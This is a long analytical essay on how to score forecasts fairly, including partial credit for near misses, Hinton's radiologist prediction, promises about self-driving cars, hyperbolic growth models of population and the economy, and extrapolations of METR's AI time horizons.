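A forecast is hardest to score when the forecasters made a mistake in presenting their own model. *AI 2027* included a graph of the length of coding task that AI would complete 80% of the time, but the AI Futures Project later found an error in it. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph's curve, but 1.04 times as fast as a typical run of the model behind it. The report card should give 0.66 for size, since readers saw the graph and could have acted on it. The 1.04 belongs under reasons, as good evidence that the model was better than the graph.

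## Whether a near miss deserves partial credit

Forecasters who can explain a miss often want credit for it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock heard many such requests while working on *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), a book based on almost twenty years of forecasts by experts on politics and economics. He asked the experts to predict events and later asked what they made of the results. Few of them were thinking about AI, but the same excuses appear in arguments about AI forecasts.

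### "Almost right" and "just off on timing"

Two of the excuses are claims of a near miss. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) calls them the close-call defence (the event almost happened) and the off-on-timing defence (it will happen eventually). LeCompte's review of the book, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists five more: the test was flawed, an unlikely shock intervened, nobody can predict such things, it was the right mistake to make, and it was bad luck.

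Tetlock's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, finds several of these in the 2004 arguments about the invasion of Iraq. Some supporters of the war said the weapons they had predicted would still turn up. Others admitted overestimating the weapons but said this had been safer than underestimating them.

Any of these excuses can be true, but nobody can refute "just off on timing" unless the forecaster gave a date. The blog Commoncog recounts Tetlock's example of a November 2010 open letter to the head of the US Federal Reserve, which warned that the bank's policy risked inflation but gave no deadline. US inflation rose above 9% in 2022, after a pandemic, and a signatory could still count that as a success.

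The same excuse is much easier to judge when the forecast has a date. The Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of a talk by Tetlock includes "Dow 36,000" among the wild predictions that experts got wrong. The phrase comes from a 1999 book that predicted the American share index would reach that level within a few years. The index reached 36,000 in 2021. The direction was right, but that would have been little help to anyone who had borrowed money to buy shares in 1999.

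Many of Tetlock's experts also said that their own misses were close, but Collins notes in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that almost nobody said the same about others who had predicted an event that didn't happen.

The excuses also seem to have kept some experts from learning. Tetlock sorted his experts by how they thought. "Hedgehogs" explained most things with one big idea, while "foxes" combined many smaller ones and doubted grand theories. Hedgehogs made more of these excuses. After a wrong forecast, they changed their views by only 19% of the amount prescribed by Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, compared with 80% after a correct one. Foxes changed theirs by about the same share either way, 59% after a wrong forecast and 60% after a correct one.

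### Changing the scores to answer the excuses

Tetlock took the complaints seriously enough to rescore the forecasts. For each question, an expert had divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding steady or gaining strength. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* gives the unadjusted results on a scale where higher is better. Foxes scored 0.015 and hedgehogs −0.025, while random guessing scored −0.01. The adjustments therefore had to close a gap of 0.04. LeCompte describes how each one fared:

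| What the experts argued | What Tetlock tried | Did hedgehogs catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Bold forecasts deserve more when they come true | Extra credit for correct forecasts of 0% or 100% | No, they had too many bold misses |
| The questions were hard | An adjustment for difficulty | No, it helped foxes too |
| The facts are in dispute | An adjustment for disputed outcomes | No, both groups disputed outcomes about equally often |
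| It was nearly right | Partial credit for near misses | Partly, but only implausibly large credit closed the gap |

Tetlock also tried to allow for "right mistakes", and Collins reports that this didn't close the gap either.

Tetlock called the near-miss credit a *fuzzy-set* adjustment. It allows an event that nearly happened to be recorded as a value between 0 and 1. The credit helped hedgehogs most, simply because they had more misses to excuse.

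An invented example shows why the credit had to be so large. A bold forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and a cautious one gives it 60%. It doesn't happen, so their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.36. Now suppose a scorer accepts that the event came close and records it as $y=0.3$ instead of 0. The scores become

$$(0.9-0.3)^2=0.36 \quad\text{and}\quad (0.6-0.3)^2=0.09.$$

Both scores have improved, but the bold forecaster is still behind. The two scores are equal only if $y$ is halfway between the forecasts, at 0.75, which would record an event that never happened as three quarters true. But if only the bold forecaster gets the credit, the scores tie at 0.36 when $y=0.3$. Credit that experts claim for themselves and refuse to their rivals can therefore change a ranking much more easily than credit that everyone gets.

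Some hedgehogs objected that the questions covered too short a period, and that their big ideas would prove right in the long run. Collins answers that hedgehogs held such different ideologies that only a few could be right about the long run. That is a good reply for politics but a weaker one for AI, because nearly all the forecasters of the 2010s agreed on the direction and could all be right about it.

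### Half marks for AI forecasts

The State of AI Report gives near-miss credit to AI forecasts every year. If a partial is worth $c$ of a hit, the score for its 33 hits and 13 partials out of 69 forecasts is

$$\frac{33+13c}{69},$$

which is 48% when $c=0$, 57% at the half credit the report uses, and 67% if every partial counts in full.

A forecast counts as a partial if it got the trend right but the company wrong, or if a number approached the stated threshold without crossing it. The report's clearest example of the first kind is a forecast about Apple and AI that runs on the user's device.

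Giving half credit for partly correct forecasts changes how the years rank. On a strict count, 2025 had the lowest score, at 20%, followed by 2018 at 38%. With half credit, 2025 scores 45% and 2018 scores 44%. Only 8 of the 59 forecasts before 2025 were graded partly correct, compared with 5 of 10 in 2025. The 2025 forecasts may have been more specific, and so had more ways to fail, or the grading may have become more lenient. The totals fit either explanation, so choosing between them requires reading the individual verdicts.

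That is possible because the State of AI Report publishes a one-line reason for every verdict and doesn't edit the original wording of its forecasts. But the people who write the forecasts also grade them, and partials leave the most room for leniency. Kurzweil graded his own predictions twice as generously as Armstrong's volunteers did, so it would be worth asking outsiders to regrade the 13 partials.

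#### Late, or not quite there?

A 2023 forecast said that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It counted as a miss a year later, but then came true. Like the 2018 forecast about chips and the trade war, it predicted that events would happen sooner than they did.

The report gives no credit for an event that happens after its one-year deadline. If the two forecasts above had counted as partials, its score with half credit for partials would rise only from 57% to 59%. If at least twelve of the 23 misses were merely too early, the score could reach 66%, but the report doesn't count how many were.

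The rule is harder to apply than it looks, because the same miss can be both late and close to the threshold. Suppose a forecast says that spending on the largest training run will reach $1 billion by a given date. Spending triples every year and stands at $900 million on that date, so it will pass $1 billion about five weeks later. A grader who looks at the amount awards half a point because spending nearly reached the threshold, while one who looks at the date awards nothing because the event was late.

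A real forecast from 2024 has the same ambiguity. It said that by the third quarter of 2025 a model about as good as OpenAI's o3 would fit in 256 gigabytes of graphics memory. jessicata, who compiled *2025 in ai predictions*, graded it "False, but close". DeepSeek's V3.1 still scored below o3, and V3.2, which scored about the same, came out a quarter late. The State of AI Report's definition would allow a partial here, since a model had approached the threshold. (The verdict doesn't mention whether either model met the memory limit.)

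Another forecast on the list said that by the end of October 2025 most people would have stopped using Adam, the usual method for adjusting a neural network during training. jessicata marked this "Partially correct" because a rival method had become popular and two well-known models had used it. That falls short of most people giving up Adam, and the forecaster also found the result more mixed than expected. Although "partially correct" sounds better than "false", this forecast did not obviously come closer than the one about o3. A scorer who wanted to average such verdicts would have to assign a number to each phrase, and should do so before reading the list.

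The one-year deadline also penalizes only one kind of timing error. A forecast that an event will happen within a year is a full hit even if the event happens within a week, so only forecasts that were too fast can lose points for timing. The State of AI Report can still underestimate change when it predicts a decline, as in what it calls its worst recent miss, when it expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off. Half credit wouldn't have helped there, because the forecast had the wrong direction.

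### Exaggeration gets cheaper

Half credit affects what people choose to predict as well as how they score. Suppose that a forecaster thinks an AI company's revenue has an 80% chance of growing next year, a 60% chance of growing by at least a fifth, and a 10% chance of at least tripling. The same beliefs allow several different predictions. If growth that falls short of the stated amount counts as a partial, these are their average scores:

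| Prediction | Hit | Partial | Miss | Strict score | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will at least triple | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| It will grow by at least a fifth | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| It will grow | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Under strict scoring, predicting that revenue will triple instead of growing by a fifth costs the forecaster half a point. With half credit it costs a quarter of a point. In general, the cost is

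$$(0.6+0.2c)-(0.1+0.7c)=0.5\,(1-c),$$

so every increase in the credit for a partial makes exaggeration cheaper, and full credit makes it free.

A forecaster may be willing to lose a quarter of a point in exchange for attention. LeCompte reports that Tetlock's more overconfident experts were also more prominent in the media. If the attention from a dramatic prediction is worth as much to a forecaster as 0.3 of a hit, tripling is the worse choice under strict scoring, with a total of 0.40 against 0.60 for not tripling. With half credit it becomes the better choice, at 0.75 against 0.70.

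Strict scoring can also reward vague predictions. In the last row, "It will grow" gets the best score under both rules, though it is the least useful of the three predictions. The State of AI Report defends its record on similar grounds, saying that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of its forecasts concern unusual events, and that predicting nothing unusual would score well but be uninformative. That is fair, but figures would make it more convincing. Its 33 hits out of 69 would be impressive if outsiders had given those events an average chance of 20% beforehand, but ordinary if they had given them 50%.

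Asking for probabilities removes most of the temptation. A forecaster can give tripling a 10% chance and lose nothing by talking about a dramatic event. Partial credit can even work with a Brier score, if the scorer records hits as 1, partials as 0.5 and misses as 0. The best answer for tripling is then the expected credit,

$$0.1\times 1+0.7\times 0.5=0.45.$$

But the forecaster then has to report 45% for an event they think has a 10% chance of happening. Anyone who reads that number without knowing the scoring rule will be badly misled, so it is better to ask for a separate probability for each grade.

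### When the direction is enough

The best argument for partial credit is that some decisions depend only on the direction. Someone choosing a forty-year career in 2016 needed to know whether machines would take over much of the writing in that job. Whether this happened in 2024 or 2032 made less difference. A forecaster who said 2032 when most people said "never" would have given good advice, and a rule that scores the two forecasts equally leaves out how much more useful the first one was.

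For other decisions, the date matters most. It mattered in Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists because a hospital might stop hiring specialists if it expects a machine to do their work soon. If the machine is ten years late, patients will wait longer for care, even if the forecast was right about the direction.

The two directions of error can also have very different costs. Let $a$ be the cost of each year by which somebody prepares too early, perhaps in idle equipment or unnecessary training, and let $b$ be the cost of each year by which they prepare too late. If they have to commit to a date $d$ in advance, the expected cost is lowest when

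$$F(d)=\frac{a}{a+b},$$

where $F(d)$ is the probability that the event has happened by $d$. At that date, the expected saving from waiting slightly longer equals the expected loss.

The invented forecaster B spread the probability evenly from 2020 to 2040, C spread it from 2026 to 2046, and the event came at the start of 2025. For a flood defence, or anything else where each late year does four times as much harm as each early one, the formula gives $F(d)=1/5$. A planner who trusted B would then be ready at the start of 2024, and one who trusted C at the start of 2030. If each early year counts as a loss of 1 and each late year as a loss of 4, the first planner loses 1 and the second loses 20. If the losses are reversed, both planners wait until the 80% date, in 2036 for B and 2042 for C, and they lose 11 and 17.

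So B's forecast led to one-twentieth of the losses that C's did for one planner, and only modestly smaller losses for the other. A rule that gave half marks for being on the right side of "not this century" would treat the two forecasters alike, because both were. No fixed fraction of credit can be right for every user of a forecast.

The same example also shows what is wrong with the "right mistake" defence. When preparing too late does four times as much harm as preparing too early, it makes sense to prepare for B's event by 2024, but B shouldn't announce 2024 as the most likely date, because B's median is still 2030. The decision to prepare early was based on that honest forecast, and the next planner needs it too, since they may lose more by preparing too early than too late. Exaggerating a danger to make people act gives them worse information, even if they were right to act.

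### Rules for fair credit

When a forecaster gave a full probability distribution over dates, a scorer doesn't need to add partial credit for timing, because the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) already rewards closeness without giving forecasters a reason to exaggerate. Rules for partial credit matter for single dates, thresholds and plain statements, which make up most of the forecasts published in the 2010s.

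The scorer should set the rules for partial credit before looking at any outcomes, including how close a forecast has to come and what happens if it names the wrong company. Otherwise the scorer can too easily find a reason to call a favourite forecaster's miss close. For forecasts that a number will reach a threshold by a deadline, the scorer must also decide whether falling just short at the deadline earns the same credit as passing the threshold soon afterwards.

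Forecasts that were too slow and too fast should get the same credit for the same proportional error. One simple way to do this is to give credit for timing ratios from 0.67 to 1.5, a factor of 1.5 either side of 1. A ten-year forecast would then earn credit if the event came 6.7 to 15 years after it was made. Yamashita's forecast for Go, with a ratio of 1.25, would qualify, while Coulom's, at 0.17, would be far outside the range. A forecast could still miss out on credit by a single day.

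Even with this window, a forecast that was too slow can earn its credit as soon as the event happens, while one that was too fast stays a miss until the event arrives. The scorer should leave the strict verdict in place and add the actual date later, as the State of AI Report did informally with its chip forecast. Until then, the forecast should get no credit for an event that hasn't happened, however likely it seems. Equal treatment also depends on which forecasts are in the collection. jessicata found that the predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated progress, but warned that people who make notable short-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive results. In such a list, extra credit for late events will mostly help forecasters who were too fast, even if the rule treats both kinds of error the same way.

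To give credit for direction, a scorer also needs a reference forecast, such as a survey from the same year, a market price or a simple continuation of the trend. If nobody recorded one, the scorer can still report the size of the error but shouldn't call the forecast directionally right.

Finally, the strict score belongs next to the lenient one, along with the number of hits, partials and misses used to calculate them. The State of AI Report already does this, so a reader who thinks a partial deserves only a quarter of a point can work out that its score is 53%.

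## Exaggerated forecasts and forecasts of hyperbolic growth

People call a forecast "hyperbolic" for two unrelated reasons. It may be hyperbole, claiming more than the evidence supported, or it may extend a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. A careful economist can fit a hyperbola without believing that anything will become infinite. Both kinds of forecast tend to predict faster change than occurs. Scorers can check a hyperbola against new data, but to score an exaggeration they have to work out what the speaker claimed.

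### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had won the ImageNet contest four years earlier, told an audience in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers no pushback from the others on stage. The New Republic quotes Hinton as saying it was "completely obvious" that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added that it might take ten years.

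Retellings of Hinton's forecast usually leave out his ten-year hedge, which makes his score worse. If "completely obvious" means a 95% chance within five years, the Brier score for the miss is 0.90. If the hedge lowers that chance to 75%, the score is 0.56. A commenter in *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* worked out that the ten-year deadline falls in November 2026.

Retellings also change the event. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Hinton declared that AI would soon kill the profession. In a June 2026 interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), Hinton himself remembered predicting that radiologists "wouldn't be reading scans anymore". But in 2016 he had said only that machines would do better, along with his advice about training. These are claims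 about different things, so it helps to score ability, deployment and jobs separately:

| Part of the claim | Position in 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: AI reads scans better than radiologists | True of some narrow tasks, not of the whole range of scans | Too fast, partly right |
| Deployment: AI reads scans without a radiologist | Radiologists mostly use AI as an aid | Too fast |
| Jobs: hospitals need few new radiologists | Demand and pay have risen | Wrong direction so far |

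The part of Hinton's forecast about ability is the closest to his expertise and the hardest to grade. Most radiology AI programs look for one condition in one type of image. Gans, drawing on an article by Deena Mousa, explains that a radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest share of a day's work. Beating radiologists at finding lung nodules is therefore a much smaller achievement than beating them at reading scans in general.

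Studies of doctors working with AI don't settle whether Hinton was right either. Smithsonian Magazine mentions a 2026 Swedish study of AI-assisted breast screening. A good result there shows that doctors and AI work well together, which isn't what Hinton predicted. Knowable Magazine adds that even an AI that was more accurate on average than a skilled radiologist would make some mistakes that people wouldn't, so somebody would still have to catch them.

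AI has been widely deployed in radiology, but mostly in a different form from the one Hinton described. According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*, the Mayo Clinic was using more than 250 AI models by 2025 and had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Some obstacles to full automation have little to do with how well the programs read scans. American regulators require a new approval when a company retrains an approved model, and insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many patients at once.

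Demand for radiologists rose, so Hinton had the wrong direction compared with a reference forecast of no change. By 2024 there was a severe shortage, and in 2025 American programs offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before. Gans gives an average income of $520,000 for 2025, over 48% more than in 2015, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives $571,000. A physician in training wrote in The New Republic that at least a few people they knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions.

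### How Hinton explains the miss

In May 2025 Hinton said he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he thinks his timeline was too short by about a factor of three, which would turn five years into fifteen and move the date to 2031. A scorer in late 2026 can't confirm that factor, and can say only that the timing ratio for machines taking over the reading of scans is at least 2.

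In June 2026 he called the prediction "way early" and gave two reasons. The first is that demand for health care is elastic, so hospitals do more scans if scans become cheaper. Radiologists' total work is the number of scans multiplied by the time they spend on each. If AI halves that time and hospitals do 2.2 times as many scans, the work rises by 10%.

The second reason is that he misjudged the job. He based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent all his time interpreting scans. Most radiologists also oversee examinations, advise other doctors and teach. According to Gans, diagnosis takes only about a third of their time. If AI took over that third, a 50% rise in patients would keep every radiologist busy.

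The second explanation is stronger than the first, because Hinton gives no estimate of how much of the extra scanning AI caused, and demand could have grown for other reasons. Still, both explanations undermine his claim that only the timing was wrong. A delay doesn't explain why cheaper scans would create more work. Asked whether there will eventually be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know, which more or less withdraws his claim about jobs. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans, but later than he first predicted.

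### Self-driving cars

The same split helps in judging companies' promises about self-driving cars. In a March 2015 TED talk, Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving project, said that his elder son was 11 and would be able to get a driving licence in four and a half years. He said that he and his team were "committed to making sure that doesn't happen". That set a deadline of about September 2019.

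In October 2016 Elon Musk told reporters that Tesla's goal was to show a car driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, "without the need for a single touch". He said he felt pretty good about it.

Musk's promise was about ability, since one demonstration would have fulfilled it, but the deadline passed without the drive. In early 2018 he said that Tesla could have done it with code written specially for the route, but that this would have been gaming the test. The 2016 survey covered only what was feasible, but Musk had promised a public demonstration, so his promise should be scored as "not done" for 2017.

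At the end of 2025, a Tesla owner, David Moss, reported a drive from Los Angeles to South Carolina in which he never had to take over. It wasn't the promised route, and he sat in the driver's seat throughout. If the drive counts as fulfilling the forecast, it took 9.2 years instead of the predicted 1.2, a timing ratio of nearly 8.

Urmson's promise depended on deployment and on how people would respond to it, so scoring only the technology would make his forecast look slightly too fast and miss most of the error. Waymo, the company that grew out of his project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That was 5.6 years after the talk, which gives a ratio of 1.2 for a car that could operate without a driver in at least one place. But he had promised that an ordinary teenager wouldn't need a licence. Teenagers were still taking driving tests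 in 2026, even though driverless taxis operated in several American cities, so the ratio for that part is at least 2.6.

### Fast progress without fast transformation

Each part depends on the one before, so a forecast about jobs should usually be much less confident than one about ability. Suppose somebody in 2016 gave AI an 80% chance of reading scans better than radiologists within five years. If that happened, they thought there was a 50% chance that hospitals would let it work alone, and if they did, a 30% chance that the number of radiologists would fall. The chance of all three is

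$$0.8\times0.5\times0.3=0.12.$$

Hinton could have been very confident about the technology and still given the loss of jobs about one chance in eight.

The writer Richard Hanania makes a broader version of this argument. He separates the prediction that AI would get much better very fast from the prediction that it would transform the world. He thinks the first was clearly right, which makes it more puzzling to him that he can't see the growth, job losses or changes to daily life that the second implied.

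The distinction is useful, but his verdict on each half is too simple. His evidence for fast progress is a long list of things people said AI would never do and that it then did, which includes only the sceptics who turned out to be wrong. The 2016 researchers expected slower progress than occurred in mathematics and much of writing, but faster progress in laundry, and even the capability forecasts in *AI 2027* were too fast. "Fast progress" is also too vague to be a forecast unless someone specifies how fast and at which tasks.

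Many predictions of transformation can't be scored yet. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected machines that could do every task around 2061, so in 2026 it is too early to say they were wrong about the effects of such machines. It is fair to score people who gave a date that has passed, as Hinton did. A forecaster who predicted rapid transformation after AI reached a stated level should not be scored until AI reaches it.

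Gans is more hopeful. Because radiology looked like the most exposed job and is thriving, he thinks people should be more confident that AI won't displace other workers. Hinton, however, expects AI to replace call-centre staff, because people won't want many more calls even if calls become cheaper. The interviewer replied that in companies using AI for simple enquiries, staff now spend longer on each call and help customers more. Neither Hinton nor the interviewer gave figures. Radiology is good evidence about jobs with varied tasks and growing demand, but weaker evidence about other jobs.

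### Was it meant as a forecast?

Some of the boldest statements, such as Urmson's commitment and Musk's goal, were not meant as probability estimates. Hinton said in 2026 that he hadn't thought of his remark as a public statement because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". A private forecast can still be wrong, and he may be confusing two occasions, since the famous version comes from a video of a conference stage.

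A scorer can label each statement as a forecast, a goal or a figure of speech before looking at the outcome, and keep a separate tally for each. A company that meets three of its ten announced goals may have set them high to motivate staff, but outsiders can still use the 30% rate to judge how much to discount the next one. A claim belongs with the forecasts if the speaker gave a date, said they were confident and repeated it. Another sign of a forecast is that the speaker would have claimed credit if the event had happened on time, as Musk almost certainly would have if a Tesla had driven itself to New York in 2017.

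Labels can make a scorer unfair to one side. Boosters predict early dates, so more of their misses are already on record. But their missed promises can also be described afterwards as "aspirations", an excuse that sceptics don't get when they wrongly predict that something will never happen.

A scorer should treat boosters and sceptics alike by taking both from the same source and period and splitting all their claims in the same way. A sceptic might have said in 2016, "No program will find anything on a scan as well as a radiologist before 2050, so radiologists' jobs are safe." That sceptic would have been right about jobs and wrong about ability, roughly the reverse of Hinton. The sceptic would score better than Hinton if the scorer looked only at employment, and worse if the scorer looked only at narrow reading tasks.

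Townhall, a conservative opinion site, uses Hinton's mistaken forecast to argue that politicians who want strict AI rules must know even less than he did, but a single forecast chosen because it failed can't support that conclusion.

### How a hyperbola grows

The mathematical meaning of "hyperbolic" has nothing to do with tone. In its simplest form, a quantity $x$ grows hyperbolically if

$$x(t)=\frac{C}{T-t},$$

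where $C$ sets the scale and $T$ is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. As $t$ gets closer to $T$, the bottom of the fraction shrinks toward zero and $x$ passes every limit. An exponential also becomes enormous, but it is still finite on any date you name.

The difference lies in the growth rate. An exponential grows by the same percentage every year. For a hyperbola, the rate is

$$\frac{1}{x}\frac{dx}{dt}=\frac{1}{T-t}=\frac{x}{C},$$

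so it rises in proportion to the quantity itself. This can happen when something speeds up its own growth, for example if more people have more ideas and those ideas feed more people. Each doubling takes half of the time that is left. If $T$ is 100 years away, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5.

The two curves look alike for a long time. Here both start at 1 and grow at 1% a year at first:

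| Years passed | Exponential | Hyperbola with $T$ at 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 50 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 90 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 99 | 2.69 | 100 |

To make a hyperbola easier to recognise, turn it upside down:

$$\frac{1}{x}=\frac{T-t}{C}.$$

This is a straight line that drops by $1/C$ every year and reaches zero at $T$. The reciprocal of an exponential also falls, but it flattens out and never reaches zero. In principle, a forecaster can plot $1/x$, draw a straight line through the points and read off the date at which it reaches zero.

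In practice, the date is very sensitive to small errors. If $1/x$ falls from $y_1$ to $y_2$ over a period, the time left after the second reading is

$$\text{length of the period}\times\frac{y_2}{y_1-y_2}.$$

Suppose $1/x$ falls from 10 to 8 in ten years. It falls by 0.2 a year, so $T$ is 40 years away. If the second reading is 8.5 instead, it falls by 0.15 a year and $T$ is about 57 years away. A 6% difference in one measurement moves the date by about 17 years.

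No real population or economy can become infinite, so a hyperbola must fail at or before $T$. A forecaster can still use one to predict that growth will keep speeding up for some time, and we can score that prediction.

### The population curve that ends on 13 November 2026

The most famous hyperbolic forecast is about people. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the curve

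$$N=\frac{1.79\times10^{11}}{(2026.87-t)^{0.99}}.$$

The exponent in the world population curve from "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is so close to 1 that the curve is almost a simple hyperbola. It typically missed the historical estimates by about 7%, and it reaches infinity on the date in the paper's title. The paper argued that people, unlike fruit flies in a bottle, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may become better at keeping itself alive.

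Von Foerster and his two coauthors gave the date a margin of 5.5 years either way, so naming the day was a joke. Time reported that von Foerster didn't really believe in an infinite population. The paper's subtitle also sets the condition that population "grows as it has grown" over the previous two millennia. But the paper was partly serious, since it claimed to predict doomsday to within about ten years and argued for limiting births. In 1962 the three published a follow-up whose title, as listed by Stuart Umpleby, contrasts "projections" with "forecasts".

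As evidence that the method was reliable, they calculated that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Most of this improvement comes from being closer to the date. As a share of the remaining wait, the error would have been about 24% for Charlemagne, 26% for Elizabeth and 14% for Napoleon, compared with 15% for the ten-year margin they claimed for their own forecast.

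Comparing the curve with what happened after 1960 is fairer. The table includes an exponential that matches the curve's population and growth rate (about 1.5% a year) in 1960. Populations are in billions, and the actual figures are rounded United Nations estimates.

| Year | Actual | Von Foerster's curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 1990 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 5.1 |
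| 2010 | 7.0 | 11.2 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 7.9 | 28.6 | 6.9 |

The doomsday curve predicted population more accurately than this exponential for forty years. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still above the curve in 1994. *End of the world in 2026?* dates the data's departure from the curve to around 2000. By 2010 the curve was far too high, and its prediction for 2020 was more than three times the actual population.

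The growth rate was an earlier sign that population would fall below the curve. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and then fell, while the curve required it to keep rising. By 1980 the curve required 2.1%, but the actual rate was about 1.8%. Umpleby could still publish a piece in *Science* in 1987 titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", because the total population had started above the curve and took years to fall below it.

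The result also depends on which exponential the hyperbolic curve is compared with. An exponential growing at 2% a year from the actual 1960 population would have been more accurate than the curve in both 1990 and 2000. But 2% was about the average growth rate for the 1960s, which nobody could have known at the start of the decade. By 2020, either exponential would have been far more accurate than the curve.

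### Roodman's model of the world economy

World population stopped growing hyperbolically because people had fewer children as they grew richer. Economic output slowed less, so later researchers fitted the same kind of curve to it. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* fitted both population and economic growth and put the singularity at 2052, give or take ten years. It interpreted the singularity as a change to a new kind of behaviour.

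*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a growth model to estimates of the world's total output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The model lets growth speed up as the economy gets larger and adds random shocks, so it produces many possible histories. In one simulated history growth explodes by 3000 BCE, and in others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. When the simulations start from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

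That range is much too narrow to use as a forecast. It covers random shocks and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Roodman says so in a note, and he doesn't expect output to become infinite. He takes the result as a sign that an economy whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could explode or collapse.

He also tested the model with a method other forecasters could copy. He fitted it only to data before a certain date, simulated many paths to the next observation, and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among them. For 1820 he used data through 1700, and the actual figure fell at the 95th percentile. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern from one to the next.

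The results for 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions. If the model were correct, the chance of this for any given three dates would be one in a thousand. All four results since 1990 were low. So the model predicted growth that was too slow for the nineteenth century and too fast for recent decades. Using data up to 2019, its median forecast for growth in 2020 was about 7%, roughly twice the average of the previous twenty years.

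*Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* (2015) argues that growth never took off in the industrial revolution, because the reciprocals of output fall in a straight line, which cannot sensibly be divided into eras. Roodman's test, which compares each new figure with what the earlier data implied, does find a break. His test is better evidence because taking reciprocals squeezes the largest values together near zero, so a doubling of output that would be obvious on another graph can look like a small wobble.

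### Curves for AI task lengths

Forecasters are now having the same argument about AI. METR gives each major model a time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) explains as how long humans take to do software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. These horizons have grown roughly exponentially with release date. Forecasters disagree about whether the growth is speeding up enough for horizons to reach infinity on a finite date.

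An infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because an AI that could do at least half of all tasks, however long, would have one even though its abilities were still limited. People fail at long tasks too, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing AI's success rate with people's instead of with a fixed 50%. On that measure, it suggests AI may match people in roughly 2026–2027, with substantial uncertainty. But it finds the claim that METR's own measure will become infinite by a finite date not very well supported so far.

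*AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026) reports that METR's original paper compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fitted best. The 2026 paper proposes an S-shaped curve instead, which would mean that growth is about to slow. It notes that it tested the fit on the same data it used to draw the curve, and that progress may not level off.

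*METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared four shapes and found that they fitted the past about equally well. They disagree about when AI will complete tasks that take a person 125 years:

| Shape of growth | Mean date for 125-year tasks | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Faster than exponential (quadratic) | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
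| Faster than exponential (power law) | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Levelling off | almost never | |

The two faster curves in the table never reach infinity on a finite date. The same analysis also fitted a curve that does, but the data barely changed the date the analyst had assumed at the start. An analyst who initially expects 2030 will get an estimate of about 2030.

Small changes in measurement have a large effect on these forecasts, because evidence of acceleration comes mostly from the latest models. In early 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had raised recent models' time horizons more than those of earlier models. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20% (METR, 2026). In the example where $1/x$ fell from 10 to 8, lowering the second value of $x$ by 20% raises $1/x$ from 8 back to 10. That leaves no growth to extrapolate, so the method no longer gives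 a forecast date.

Most other measures of AI give no date either. In *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-serious exercise, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five of them. For four, including MMLU scores and the price of running a model, the fit kept improving as the singularity date $T$ moved later, so the resulting "date" was simply the latest one tested. Only the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour gave a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. He concludes that excitement is growing hyperbolically while the machines improve at a steady pace. The exercise used only five measures, one with just two data points, so it is weak evidence about AI.

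Forecasters can avoid some of the argument about a curve's shape by choosing a measure that needs fewer doublings to reach its target. Lifland and colleagues write that people strongly disagree about how far task lengths will accelerate, and that nobody knows what length would mean AI could replace a company's programmers. In August 2026 they also started using the speedup AI gives programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a twofold speedup at that time and a twentyfold speedup for an AI that could replace the programmers, with the speedup minus 1 doubling every five months. Going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. An error about the curve's shape matters less over four doublings than over dozens. Their methods based on task lengths, speedups and revenue gave similar dates, though the same three people chose the inputs for all of them.

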